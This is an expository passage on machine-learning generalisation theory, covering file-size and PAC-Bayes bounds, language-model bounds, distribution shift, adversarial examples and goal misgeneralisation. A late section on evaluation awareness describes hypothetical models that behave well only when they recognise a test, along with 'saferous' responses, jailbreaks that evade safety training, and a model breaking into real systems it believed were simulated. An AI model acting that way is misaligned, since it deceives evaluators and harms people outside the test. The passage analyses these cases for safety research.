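The bounds for randomly guessed networks depend on the size of a small network that nobody can find. A related bound depends instead on the size of the file that stores the trained network, which anyone can measure. Since 2017, researchers have used this bound and similar ones to prove limits on the error of networks with millions, and later billions, of weights. These limits are often far above the networks' actual error, and they usually apply to an altered version of the network.

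### A bound based on file size

The finite-class formula sets the same limit for every rule. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, it requires about 220 billion examples, because the limit has to hold for every possible setting of the weights. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a short proof of a version that allows tighter limits for some rules than for others.

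Before seeing any data, the designer gives each rule h a weight P(h), and the weights add up to at most 1. The class can be infinite as long as its members can be listed one after another. For a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with n independent examples gives

Pr [ true error ≥ training error + t ] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

The next step is to pick a different t for each rule, so that the right-hand side equals P(h) · δ. This gives

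t(h) = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The chance that at least one rule exceeds its own limit is at most the sum of P(h) · δ over all the rules, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule stays within its limit, including the one that training selects. The result is structural risk minimisation with a separate class for each rule.

File sizes can supply the weights. Suppose engineers agree in advance on a format in which no valid file is the beginning of another. As in Solomonoff's prior, each file of C bits can then have the weight 2^(−C), and these weights add up to at most 1. Setting P(h) = 2^(−C) gives

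true error ≤ training error + √( (C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Suppose a spam filter's file takes up a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and δ = 0.05. With 100 million independent examples, the square root is √(693,150 / 200,000,000), so the generalisation gap is at most about 0.06, or six percentage points. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 2.6, or 260 percentage points, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

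The term with δ hardly matters here, so the limit on the gap is close to

0.59 · √(C / n),

which depends only on the number of bits per example. At 0.01 bits per example it is six percentage points, and above about 2.9 bits per example it is more than 100%. For 50,000 examples to give a limit of ten points, the file would have to be about 1,400 bits long, or 180 bytes.

Unlike the VC dimension, this bound can differ between true and random labels. There are 10^n ways to label n photographs with ten categories, and far fewer short files than that. A network that reproduces random labels therefore almost always needs a file with at least about 3.3 bits per photograph, which makes the bound vacuous. True labels follow patterns, so a network stored in a much smaller file may reproduce most of them.

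### Bounds for a spread of networks

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, cover a whole spread of networks instead of one. The designer again fixes the weights P in advance. After training, the designer chooses a probability distribution Q over networks, usually concentrated around the trained one. Apart from small logarithmic terms, the bound is the same as before with C · ln 2 replaced by

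KL(Q, P) = the average over Q of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

Suppose a weight can take 1,024 values, all equally likely under P. Storing one exact value takes 10 bits. If the network works equally well with any of 128 neighbouring values, Q can be uniform over them, and KL is log₂(1,024/128) = 3 bits. For a million such weights, the total falls from 10 million bits to 3 million. The bound is therefore tighter for networks that tolerate small changes to their weights, a property that measures of sharpness are also meant to detect.

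The guarantee limits the average error over the spread, as if the filter drew new weights from Q for every message. Q can also be a single network, which gives almost the same result as the file-size bound. PAC-Bayes therefore also covers networks that are not randomised, and Wilson calls the opposite view a misconception.

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to obtain a non-vacuous bound for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits, added random noise to its weights, and adjusted the spread of the noise to make the bound as low as possible. The bound limits the classification error of the randomised network, not the original one. When they trained on random labels, the bound was vacuous.

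### Compressed image networks

For ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, the file-size bound is below 100% only if the file is smaller than about 460 kilobytes, even if the network makes no training errors. A network with five million 16-bit weights takes up 10 megabytes. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed a trained network and obtained a non-vacuous bound on the compressed version's classification error on ImageNet.

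Later work built compression into the training itself. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues started from random weights and trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random table converts into changes to all the weights. A program can regenerate the starting weights and the table from a random seed, so the compressed file needs to contain little more than the short list. On CIFAR-10, they proved with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights had a classification error of at most 16.6%.

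That figure is close to the error rates of ordinary networks, but engineers would not normally train a network like the certified one. Zhang and Louis found that most of such a bound came from the compressed network's training error, which rose as the training set grew. They concluded that the bound may reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original network predicts well.

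### Language models and whole documents

Language models raise two further problems. First, their examples are not independent. A model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* by treating each document as one example.

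The second problem is that the log loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality requires a limit. The solution is to *smooth* the model by mixing its predictions with a uniform guess over all V tokens:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) · model's probability + α / V.

With V = 50,257 and α = 0.1, no token can have a loss above about 18.9 bits, and the smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token.

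Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 124 million weights, on web pages from the OpenWebText collection. Even with ten million documents, storing the weights at 16 bits each would take about 200 bits per document, far too many for a useful bound. They therefore trained the model from scratch in a compressed form. They wrote the change to each table of weights as the product of two thin tables, so that 8,000 numbers can replace a million, and they generated those numbers from a still shorter list.

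The table shows the proven error bounds. A top-1 error is a token that differs from the model's most likely guess, and a top-100 error is a token outside its 100 most likely guesses.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Limit on top-1 error | Limit on top-100 error | Limit on loss (bits per token) | Measured loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed during training | 96.41% | 58.34% | 12.12 | 10.53 |
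| Original | 100% | 100% | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 99.99% | 99.80% | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The certified model is provably better than guessing, but it is a poor language model. A loss of 10.53 bits means it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,500, compared with 1 in 20 for the original model. The certified model's text is often ungrammatical. The original model writes reasonable sentences, but its bound is vacuous.

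The bound depends on structure in the text. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the limit on top-1 error became vacuous. The limit on the loss hardly changed with model size, staying between 11.95 and 12.12 bits for five sizes up to 849 million weights. The larger models did not need proportionally larger files.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

A text dataset has far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count each token as an example even though tokens depend on one another.

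The difference between the model's actual loss on a token and its expected loss given all the preceding text is zero on average, whatever that text was. The same is true of a gambler's winnings in a series of fair games, even if the gambler chooses each stake based on earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits the sum of such differences much as Hoeffding's inequality limits the sum of independent ones. The file-size bound therefore holds with n equal to the number of tokens.

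With so many more examples, much milder compression is enough. Lotfi and colleagues used public versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models whose weights other engineers had rounded to about two bits each after normal training. They calculated the bounds using Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how much the file size contributes to the limit on top-1 error, using the formula 0.59 · √(C / n) and two bits per weight.

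| Model | Limit on loss (bits per token) | Limit on top-1 error | Part due to file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.50% | 6 points |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.85% | 9 points |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.26% | 20 points |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% | |

These certified models write good text. The largest fits the data best but has the weakest guarantee, because its file is ten times as large as the smallest model's and the amount of text is the same.

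Counting tokens also changes what the bound covers. The bound limits the expected loss when the text before each token stays as it was in the data and only the next token is drawn again. If the data contain "The meeting will take place on" followed by "Monday", the bound accounts for the possibility that "Tuesday" could have come next, but it does not cover an opening that never occurs in the data.

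Lotfi and colleagues reply that this is still a demanding test, since many different tokens can follow most openings and a model cannot do well by memorising the one it saw in training. For GPT-2 models of several sizes, they estimated the quantity that the bound limits, using LLaMA2 to draw the new tokens. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other language tasks. This is encouraging, but the models all belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so almost any measure of quality would rank them in the same order.

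In antibody design, the fixed openings match how people use the model. Biologists often start from a known amino acid sequence and ask a model which changes to make. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the limit on top-1 error was 19.4%, compared with 96.56% for guessing.

### Bounds that tighten with scale

The LLaMA2 bounds get weaker as the models grow because the amount of text stays the same. In practice, developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. They used the Pythia research models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, and the public text collection used to train them.

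Their bound also keeps the preceding text fixed, but it takes into account how much the loss varies from token to token. If the loss varies little, the main term shrinks in proportion to the file size per token instead of its square root. Let c be the file size per training token, multiplied by ln 2. The bound, with losses in natural logarithms (*nats*), is

loss of certified version ≤ training loss of original + c · ln V + s · √c + √(2c) + rounding loss.

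The certified version is a copy of the model with rounded weights and smoothed predictions. V is the number of possible tokens, s measures how much the loss varies, and the rounding loss is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

Finzi and colleagues give typical values of V = 50,000, three bits per weight, and about 0.1 for both s and the rounding loss. They round c to 1/9. The four added terms are then about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, which add up to 1.8 nats. With a training loss of 2 nats, the limit is 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. A loss of 2 nats means the correct token gets a typical probability of about 1 in 7, and a loss of 3.8 nats means it gets about 1 in 45.

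The loss of larger models varies less, and it rises less when engineers round the weights. But at a fixed number of bits per weight, these improvements affect only 0.13 of the 1.8 nats in the example. The rest depends on c, so the bound improves substantially with size only if larger models need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues present evidence that they do, and argue that the information a model takes in from its training data grows more slowly than its number of weights. Many models are trained on more than 20 tokens per weight, which makes c smaller and the bound tighter.

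### Whether the old tools explain deep learning

Wilson, who co-wrote all three papers on language models, argues that these results remove much of the mystery about deep learning. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no one had found a precise formal measure by which large networks that predict well are simple. Wilson considers compressed file size to be such a measure, and the theory behind it is decades old.

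His general principle is a *soft inductive bias*, which means that the learner can use any rule but training favours simple ones. He illustrates this with a polynomial with powers of x up to 150. Training penalises the square of each coefficient, and the penalty doubles with each higher power. If the data follow a simple curve, the model fits them mostly with low powers, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. In another test, a polynomial with powers up to 15 and a similar penalty did at least as well as both an unpenalised one and a quadratic, at every sample size and on all three problems he tried.

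Models other than neural networks can therefore also fit noise and still predict well on structured data. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, to reproduce the results Zhang and colleagues got when they replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. He accepts that networks are unusual in other ways, such as their ability to learn which inputs to treat as similar.

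The file-size bound shows that a network with a small file and a low training error is likely to have a low true error. It doesn't explain why training finds such a network, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks compress better. He favours the volume hypothesis, in which the optimiser's own bias is not essential, and cites Chiang and colleagues' experiments with guess-and-check. But in Peleg and Hein's version of those experiments, gradient descent made less than a quarter as many errors as guessing.

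Ebtekar and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that theory can rule out overfitting (a true error far above the training error) or underfitting (a high training error), but not both. A small class of rules prevents overfitting but may contain no rule that fits the data. A soft preference over all possible rules ensures that some rule fits, but its penalty is small only if the preference happens to suit the task.

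The file-size bound shows this trade-off. Suppose 50,000 messages each have one of two labels. There are 2^50,000 ways to label them, but fewer than 2^1,401 files of at most 1,400 bits. For nearly all labellings, no file that short comes close to fitting. For those labellings, a designer must accept either a high training error from short files or a large penalty from long ones. Anyone can calculate the bound after training, but nobody can promise beforehand that it will be low.

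Like the VC dimension, the file-size bound gives no reason to prefer one kind of rule to another. A file format could make the computer reverse a filter's output whenever a message has an odd number of letters. The files would have the same lengths as before, and the theorem would still hold. PAC-Bayes has the same property because, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, applying the same reversible transformation to P and Q does not change the KL.

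### Preferring accessible rules

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to replace simplicity with *accessibility*, meaning how briefly one can specify a rule given everything one already knows. In their example, someone with no relevant information needs the full text of *Hamlet* to specify it. Someone with decompression software needs only a compressed file, someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title.

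Their theorem on Solomonoff's mixture with access to all this information, mentioned earlier, limits how far any rival can beat this ideal predictor. Apart from a constant,

log loss of the ideal predictor − log loss of the rival ≤ information in the rival's code about the data.

The right-hand side is the number of bits by which access to the rival's code shortens the description of the data. Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 coin tosses. A rival whose code lists the results has a loss of zero, and the ideal predictor has a loss of about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this difference because the list contains 1,000 bits of information about the data. A list from a different set of tosses would be just as long but contain almost no information about the data, so the rival's loss could be at most slightly lower than the ideal predictor's.

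Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program cannot reliably create such information. On average, a program n bits long generates code that contains at most about n bits of new information about the data. A designer who starts from the same knowledge therefore cannot reliably build a much better predictor. This gives a reason for the preference without assuming that the world is simple, but it does not ensure that the predictions are accurate.

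The theorem also covers only log loss. If the loss is instead the number of wrong guesses, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which the ideal predictor is wrong every time. At least one of two simple rivals, one always guessing 0 and the other always guessing 1, is right at least half the time on that sequence, although its code contains almost no information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences occur naturally, but leave a theorem for other losses to future work.

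The file-size bound can use prior knowledge in a similar way. If a company adapts a published model, it can fix that model in advance as part of the file format and count only the file that describes its changes. If the changes take up 100,000 bits, ten million new examples are enough to limit the gap to six percentage points, however large the published model is. The company must choose the published model without looking at the new examples.

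### Next-token loss and obedience

None of the language-model bounds limits how often a model disobeys an instruction. The part of the LLaMA2 bound that comes from file size is about six percentage points for the smallest model, or 76 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a reply to an instruction, the model could predict all 120 million such tokens wrongly without exceeding the bound.

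Predicting text well is also different from obeying requests. People in ordinary text often ignore or refuse requests, and a model with the lowest possible loss would predict those responses as often as they occur. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA2, which Meta had trained further for dialogue, had weaker bounds than the original models. The extra training made them worse at predicting the next token of ordinary text, so the weaker bounds resulted from a change that Meta intended.

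The same theorem would apply to obedience if each example were an instruction and the loss were 1 whenever the model disobeyed it. Limiting the gap to six percentage points for the smallest LLaMA2 model, at two bits per weight, would require about 1.2 trillion instructions and a judgement of the model's response to each. If the company fixed the original model in advance and its changes to that model took up 100,000 bits, ten million instructions would be enough, provided they were drawn independently from the same source as those the model would later receive.

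## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

With ten million independently drawn instructions, a company could put an upper bound on how often its adapted language model disobeys further instructions from the same source. If the source changes, the theorem gives no bound. A rule that is never wrong on the old distribution can be wrong on every input that only the new one produces. A change in the distribution of inputs is called *distribution shift*, and a guarantee that covers it needs an assumption about how the old and new inputs are related.

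### A bound for a new source

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much error a shift can add. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of one group of users and then goes to a new user. Their theorem states that, for every rule in the hypothesis class,

error on new mail ≤ error on old mail + divergence + λ.

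The *divergence* is the largest difference, for any pair of rules in the class, between how often they disagree on old mail and how often they disagree on new mail. λ is the lowest sum of errors on old and new mail that any single rule in the class can reach.

The proof uses the rule h* that reaches this lowest sum, λ. A filter h can be wrong about a new message only if h* is wrong about it or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new mail is at most their rate on old mail plus the divergence. On old mail, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their errors there. The error of h on new mail is therefore at most its error on old mail, plus the divergence, plus λ, which is the sum of the errors of h* on old and new mail.

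Suppose a class contains only two rules, one that blocks unknown senders and one that blocks fraudulent offers. On the company's old mail, both rules are right about every message. The new user is a sales agent, and 20% of her mail is genuine enquiries from unknown senders. The two rules disagree on exactly those messages, so the divergence is 20 percentage points. The rule that blocks fraudulent offers makes no errors on the old mail or on hers, so λ is zero. The bound on the error for her mail is then 20% for both rules. This is the exact error of the rule that blocks unknown senders, but it is far too pessimistic for the other rule, whose error is zero.

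Before the filter goes into use, the company can estimate only the error on old mail. To estimate the divergence, it needs a sample of the new user's messages, but not their labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to do this by training a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones. This classifier must be one that flags the messages that some pair of filters would label differently. If the best such classifier mistakes 30% of old messages for new and 30% of new ones for old, the estimated divergence is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, or 40 points. Finding the best one is usually infeasible, and a worse one makes the divergence look smaller than it is.

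The estimate also has a sampling error. Even for filters that only compare a score with a threshold, 10,000 unlabelled messages from each source add about 19 points to the bound at 95% confidence. The method fails for a network that can fit any labels, because the second classifier can memorise which messages are old. The estimated divergence is 100 points even if both samples came from the same mailbox.

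λ is harder still to estimate, because it depends on the new user's labels. Suppose 10% of everyone's mail is newsletters, which the company's staff call spam and the new user wants to read. The messages look the same in both mailboxes, so the divergence is zero. But any rule is wrong about each newsletter either for the staff or for the user, so λ is at least 10%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes the same limit: a divergence of zero may not be enough for a model to transfer successfully. No quantity of unlabelled mail would reveal the disagreement.

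The remedy is to label some of the new mail. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that gives the new examples a weight of α and the old ones a weight of 1 − α. The weighted error differs from the error on new mail by at most (1 − α) times the sum of the divergence and λ. If that sum is 20 points and the new mail gets three-quarters of the weight, the difference is at most 5 points. Putting too much weight on a few new examples increases the estimation error. In their tests on product reviews, an intermediate weight did better than either source alone.

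### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Spammers look for wording that gets past the filter rather than drawing their messages at random. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to cause a mistake. A classifier can have a true error near zero and still have such an input close to almost every ordinary one, because random sampling almost never produces adversarial examples. Nagarajan and Kolter's network for telling two spheres apart had such inputs near its training points.

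*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much additional data is needed to resist such changes in a simple model. Suppose each message is a list of a million numbers. Each number averages either 1 or −1 in spam and the opposite in wanted mail, but the learner does not know which numbers have which sign. Random variation with a standard deviation of 10 hides the pattern in any single number.

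One labelled message is enough to learn a good filter. The learner uses the message's numbers as weights, with their signs reversed if the message is wanted mail. On a new message, the score for the right answer averages about a million and typically differs from that by only about 100,000, so the filter is almost never wrong.

Suppose an adversary can change each number by up to 0.5, a twentieth of its ordinary variation. The best attack moves every number against the sign of its weight. Weights learned from one message are mostly noise and have an average size of about 8, so the attack subtracts about 0.5 × 8 × 1,000,000 = 4 million from the score. The filter is then wrong nearly every time. If the learner averages 25 messages, the noise in the weights shrinks to a fifth and their average size falls to about 1.8, so the attack subtracts only about 900,000. The remaining score is still more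 than four times its typical chance variation, so the filter withstands the attack.

In general, let each input have d numbers, let the adversary change each by up to ε, and let the random variation grow like the fourth root of d. One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging resists the adversary with a number of examples proportional to

ε² · √d,

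and that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, again up to a constant, every method has an expected error close to 50% under attack. A hundred times as many numbers per input therefore requires roughly ten times as many examples. The lower bound does not even need an adversary who studies the particular filter, because the proof uses only one fixed change for each class. It therefore also covers some shifts that happen without any malice.

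The number of examples needed to resist small changes to the input depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose numbers are all 1 or −1. Linear rules again need many more examples to resist the changes, but a rule that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 removes them and needs no more data than it would without them. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why networks in 2018 reached about 90% accuracy on them under attack. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a network that fitted all its training images even under attack had a test accuracy of about 87% on ordinary images and 47% on attacked ones.

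Part of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary error and instability, which is how often a small change to the input alters the prediction. Measuring instability requires no labels. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can lower the accuracy of adversarially trained models on unaltered inputs.

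Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, proved that for some tasks no amount of data is enough while the size of the network stays fixed. They constructed a family of two-label tasks on which, given enough examples, three things are true with high probability:

- some ReLU network of the chosen size labels every training and validation example correctly;
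- for every network of that size, however anyone trained it, one tiny change to at most two of the input numbers leads to a wrong answer on at least q of those examples;
- a network of a different size labels all the examples correctly and remains correct in a small neighbourhood around each.

For a network with one hidden layer of N units, "enough" examples means a constant times (q · (N + 1))^(3/2), if the permitted chance of failure is not too small. With 99 hidden units and q = 10, that is about 32,000 times the constant. Using a thousand times as many examples raises the guaranteed number of unstable examples a hundredfold but lowers their guaranteed share. The accurate networks fail because they rely on a feature that predicts the label well but changes abruptly when the input changes slightly.

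Bastounis and colleagues contrast this result with the no-free-lunch theorem, in which each learning method has its own bad distribution. In their theorem, networks of every fixed size fail on the same distribution once there is enough data, even though a stable network exists. They offer this as the reason years of work have not eliminated adversarial examples. But the theorem covers specially constructed tasks, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs or spam is one of them. The stable network's guarantee is also weak, because the neighbourhood in which it is certain to be right becomes 10,000 times narrower whenever the number of examples grows tenfold.

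### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A shift in the inputs can expose a model's faults even when nobody is attacking it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave quite differently on data from other distributions, and the procedure has no way to choose between them.

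In one study, researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs, altered photographs and ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
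| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The fall in average accuracy is the usual effect of distribution shift. The last column shows underspecification. The 50 networks score almost the same on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones it would not be unusual for one to score 17% and another 22%. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the altered images. A typical pair of networks gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of ObjectNet's.

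A larger network pretrained on about 300 million other images was more accurate on every test. However, its accuracy on photographs with changed contrast still varied about 20 times as much between runs as its ordinary accuracy did.

The same thing happened with a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions with different random starting weights in the final stage. Two of the versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type that was absent from the training data. A hospital with the fifth type of camera could not have told from the ordinary test results which version to install.

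Some failures have a cause other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information that is not in the rest of the picture, so the rule with the lowest error on the training distribution has to use them. Every well-trained network would therefore learn to rely on the marks, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce this. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, may well return a model that works in the new setting, but it cannot be relied on to do so.

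### The agent that ran past the coin

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and receives a reward of 10 for getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

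Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but uses them for something other than what its makers rewarded. "Goal" here describes how the agent behaves and does not imply that it has intentions.

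Three rules, "go to the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall at the end", earned exactly the same reward in every training level. In a further experiment that separated the last rule from the other two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agent was trained together with a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The same training had thus led the agent to substitute moving right for the coin, and the critic to substitute the wall.

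An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so a raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The study attributes the small difference to the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive.

Varying the training levels helps a lot. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected them wherever they were. But how much variety is needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent kept heading for the top right corner until the region where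 the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

The substitute goal need not be a place. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

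Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they are simpler or give more frequent feedback. The preference for simple functions that helps networks predict well on ordinary data may therefore also make an agent more likely to learn "go right" than "go to the coin".

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar inputs

An agent's actions affect the inputs it receives next, so an error can itself cause a distribution shift, unlike a spam filter's mistakes, which do not affect which message arrives next.

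Even without that effect, small error rates add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over 10,000 steps, a mistake is practically certain. Keeping the chance below 1% over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

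If an agent with a 0.1% error rate recovers from each mistake, the expected number of mistakes in 1,000 steps is only one. But its training may not cover recovery. For example, a program that learns to drive by copying a careful human driver sees how to stay in the middle of the lane, but it sees few examples of how to get back from the verge. Its 0.1% error rate applies to positions that the human reaches. After one mistake, it may be in a position that the human never reached, where nothing limits its error rate.

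In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell turned this into a theorem about *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let the task last T steps, and let ε be the learner's error rate on the situations the expert meets. Then

expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the expert + ε · T².

The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T further ones. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, it allows an additional loss of 10, compared with 0.1 if the learner always recovered at once. At 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is vacuous because the total loss cannot exceed that. In the worst case, where the first mistake ruins every later step, direct calculation gives an expected 368 bad steps out of 1,000.

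Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in 2011. They let the learner act, asked the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and added the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little extra loss, the learner's additional loss grows in proportion to T instead of its square. The method needs an expert who can judge unfamiliar situations and a setting where the learner's mistakes are acceptable while it gathers examples.

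A language model also creates its own inputs, because each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. The error bounds that count tokens assume the preceding text stays as it was in the data, so they do not cover a long answer in which the model builds on its own earlier mistake.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Tests show how a model will behave in real use only if it behaves the same way in both. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Suppose the hypothesis class contains one rule that always behaves well and another that behaves well in tests and badly everywhere else. These rules never disagree in tests and always disagree in use, so the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is 100 points and the bound is vacuous, however many tests the model passes.

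If a model can recognise tests, its test scores are weaker evidence of how it will behave outside them, because a model that behaved well only in tests it recognised could get the same scores. Recognising tests does not necessarily mean that a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it.

A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat real use as a test. Suppose engineers test a model's skill at breaking into computers and tell it that all the targets are simulated, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet. If the model relies on what it was told and disregards signs that its surroundings are real, it may break into a real company's systems.

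If every practice exercise is a simulation, a model that attacks whatever the task names will succeed, and so will a model that first checks whether the target is real. Training on such exercises therefore cannot favour the model that checks, just as training on levels with the coin at the end could not favour an agent that went for the coin over one that went to the end of the level.

Ebtekar and colleagues call a response "saferous" if it is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E always holds during training, safe and saferous behaviour fit the training data equally well. They adapted the word from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue.

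The condition E could be "this is a test", or it could be something nobody has thought of. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by making such a condition false. For example, a jailbreak might put a forbidden request in a form that the safety training never included.

They also propose a way to frame the question of whether a fault of this kind lies in the algorithm or in the data. Some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether the background shows water. One can ask whether Solomonoff's ideal predictor would do the same with the same information. If it would not, a better algorithm could help. If it would, people who find the mistake obvious must be relying on knowledge missing from the training data, and engineers should supply that knowledge. Nobody can run the ideal predictor, so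 for now this comparison cannot be used as a test.

### Training on every possible input

Engineers can rule out a particular E by adding examples in which it fails, as the randomly placed coins did. One could imagine ruling out every E by training on endless examples of every possible input, so that the model would never encounter anything new.

A trained model will be right on every input, however rare or common, if each input has exactly one right answer, the hypothesis class contains the rule that always gives it, and the search finds that rule. But these strict conditions exclude most of what makes distribution shift difficult.

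Suppose 60% of the users whose mail trains a spam filter call a certain newsletter spam, but only 30% of the users who later receive the filter do. With unlimited data from the first group, the filter learns the exact figure of 60% and blocks the newsletter, which is the best choice for that group. For the second group, it is wrong 70% of the time. The newsletter already appears many times in the training data, and more examples from the first group would not reduce this error.

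Adding mail from the second group helps only if it makes up more than a third of the examples. If its share is q, the share of "spam" labels for the newsletter is 0.6 − 0.3q, which must fall below one half before the filter lets the newsletter through. If a company collected one message from the second group for every 99 from the first, the filter would still block the newsletter, even with unlimited data from both groups.

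The frequencies of messages in the training data also matter when every message has a single right label, if no filter in the class can label them all correctly. A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish "pay now, do not wait" from "do not pay now, wait". If one is a fraudster's demand and the other is a colleague's warning, the filter must mislabel one of them, and empirical risk minimisation selects a filter that mislabels whichever is less common in the training data.

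Unlimited data therefore removes uncertainty about the training distribution but does not make it the right distribution. Someone still has to decide how much each input should count. How often an agent meets each input in use also depends partly on its own actions, so changing its behaviour changes which mistakes matter most. Unless the designer gives it more weight, an input that turns up once in a million steps has a millionth of the weight in the average, even if a mistake on it would be disastrous.

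## What testing and theory can support in a safety claim

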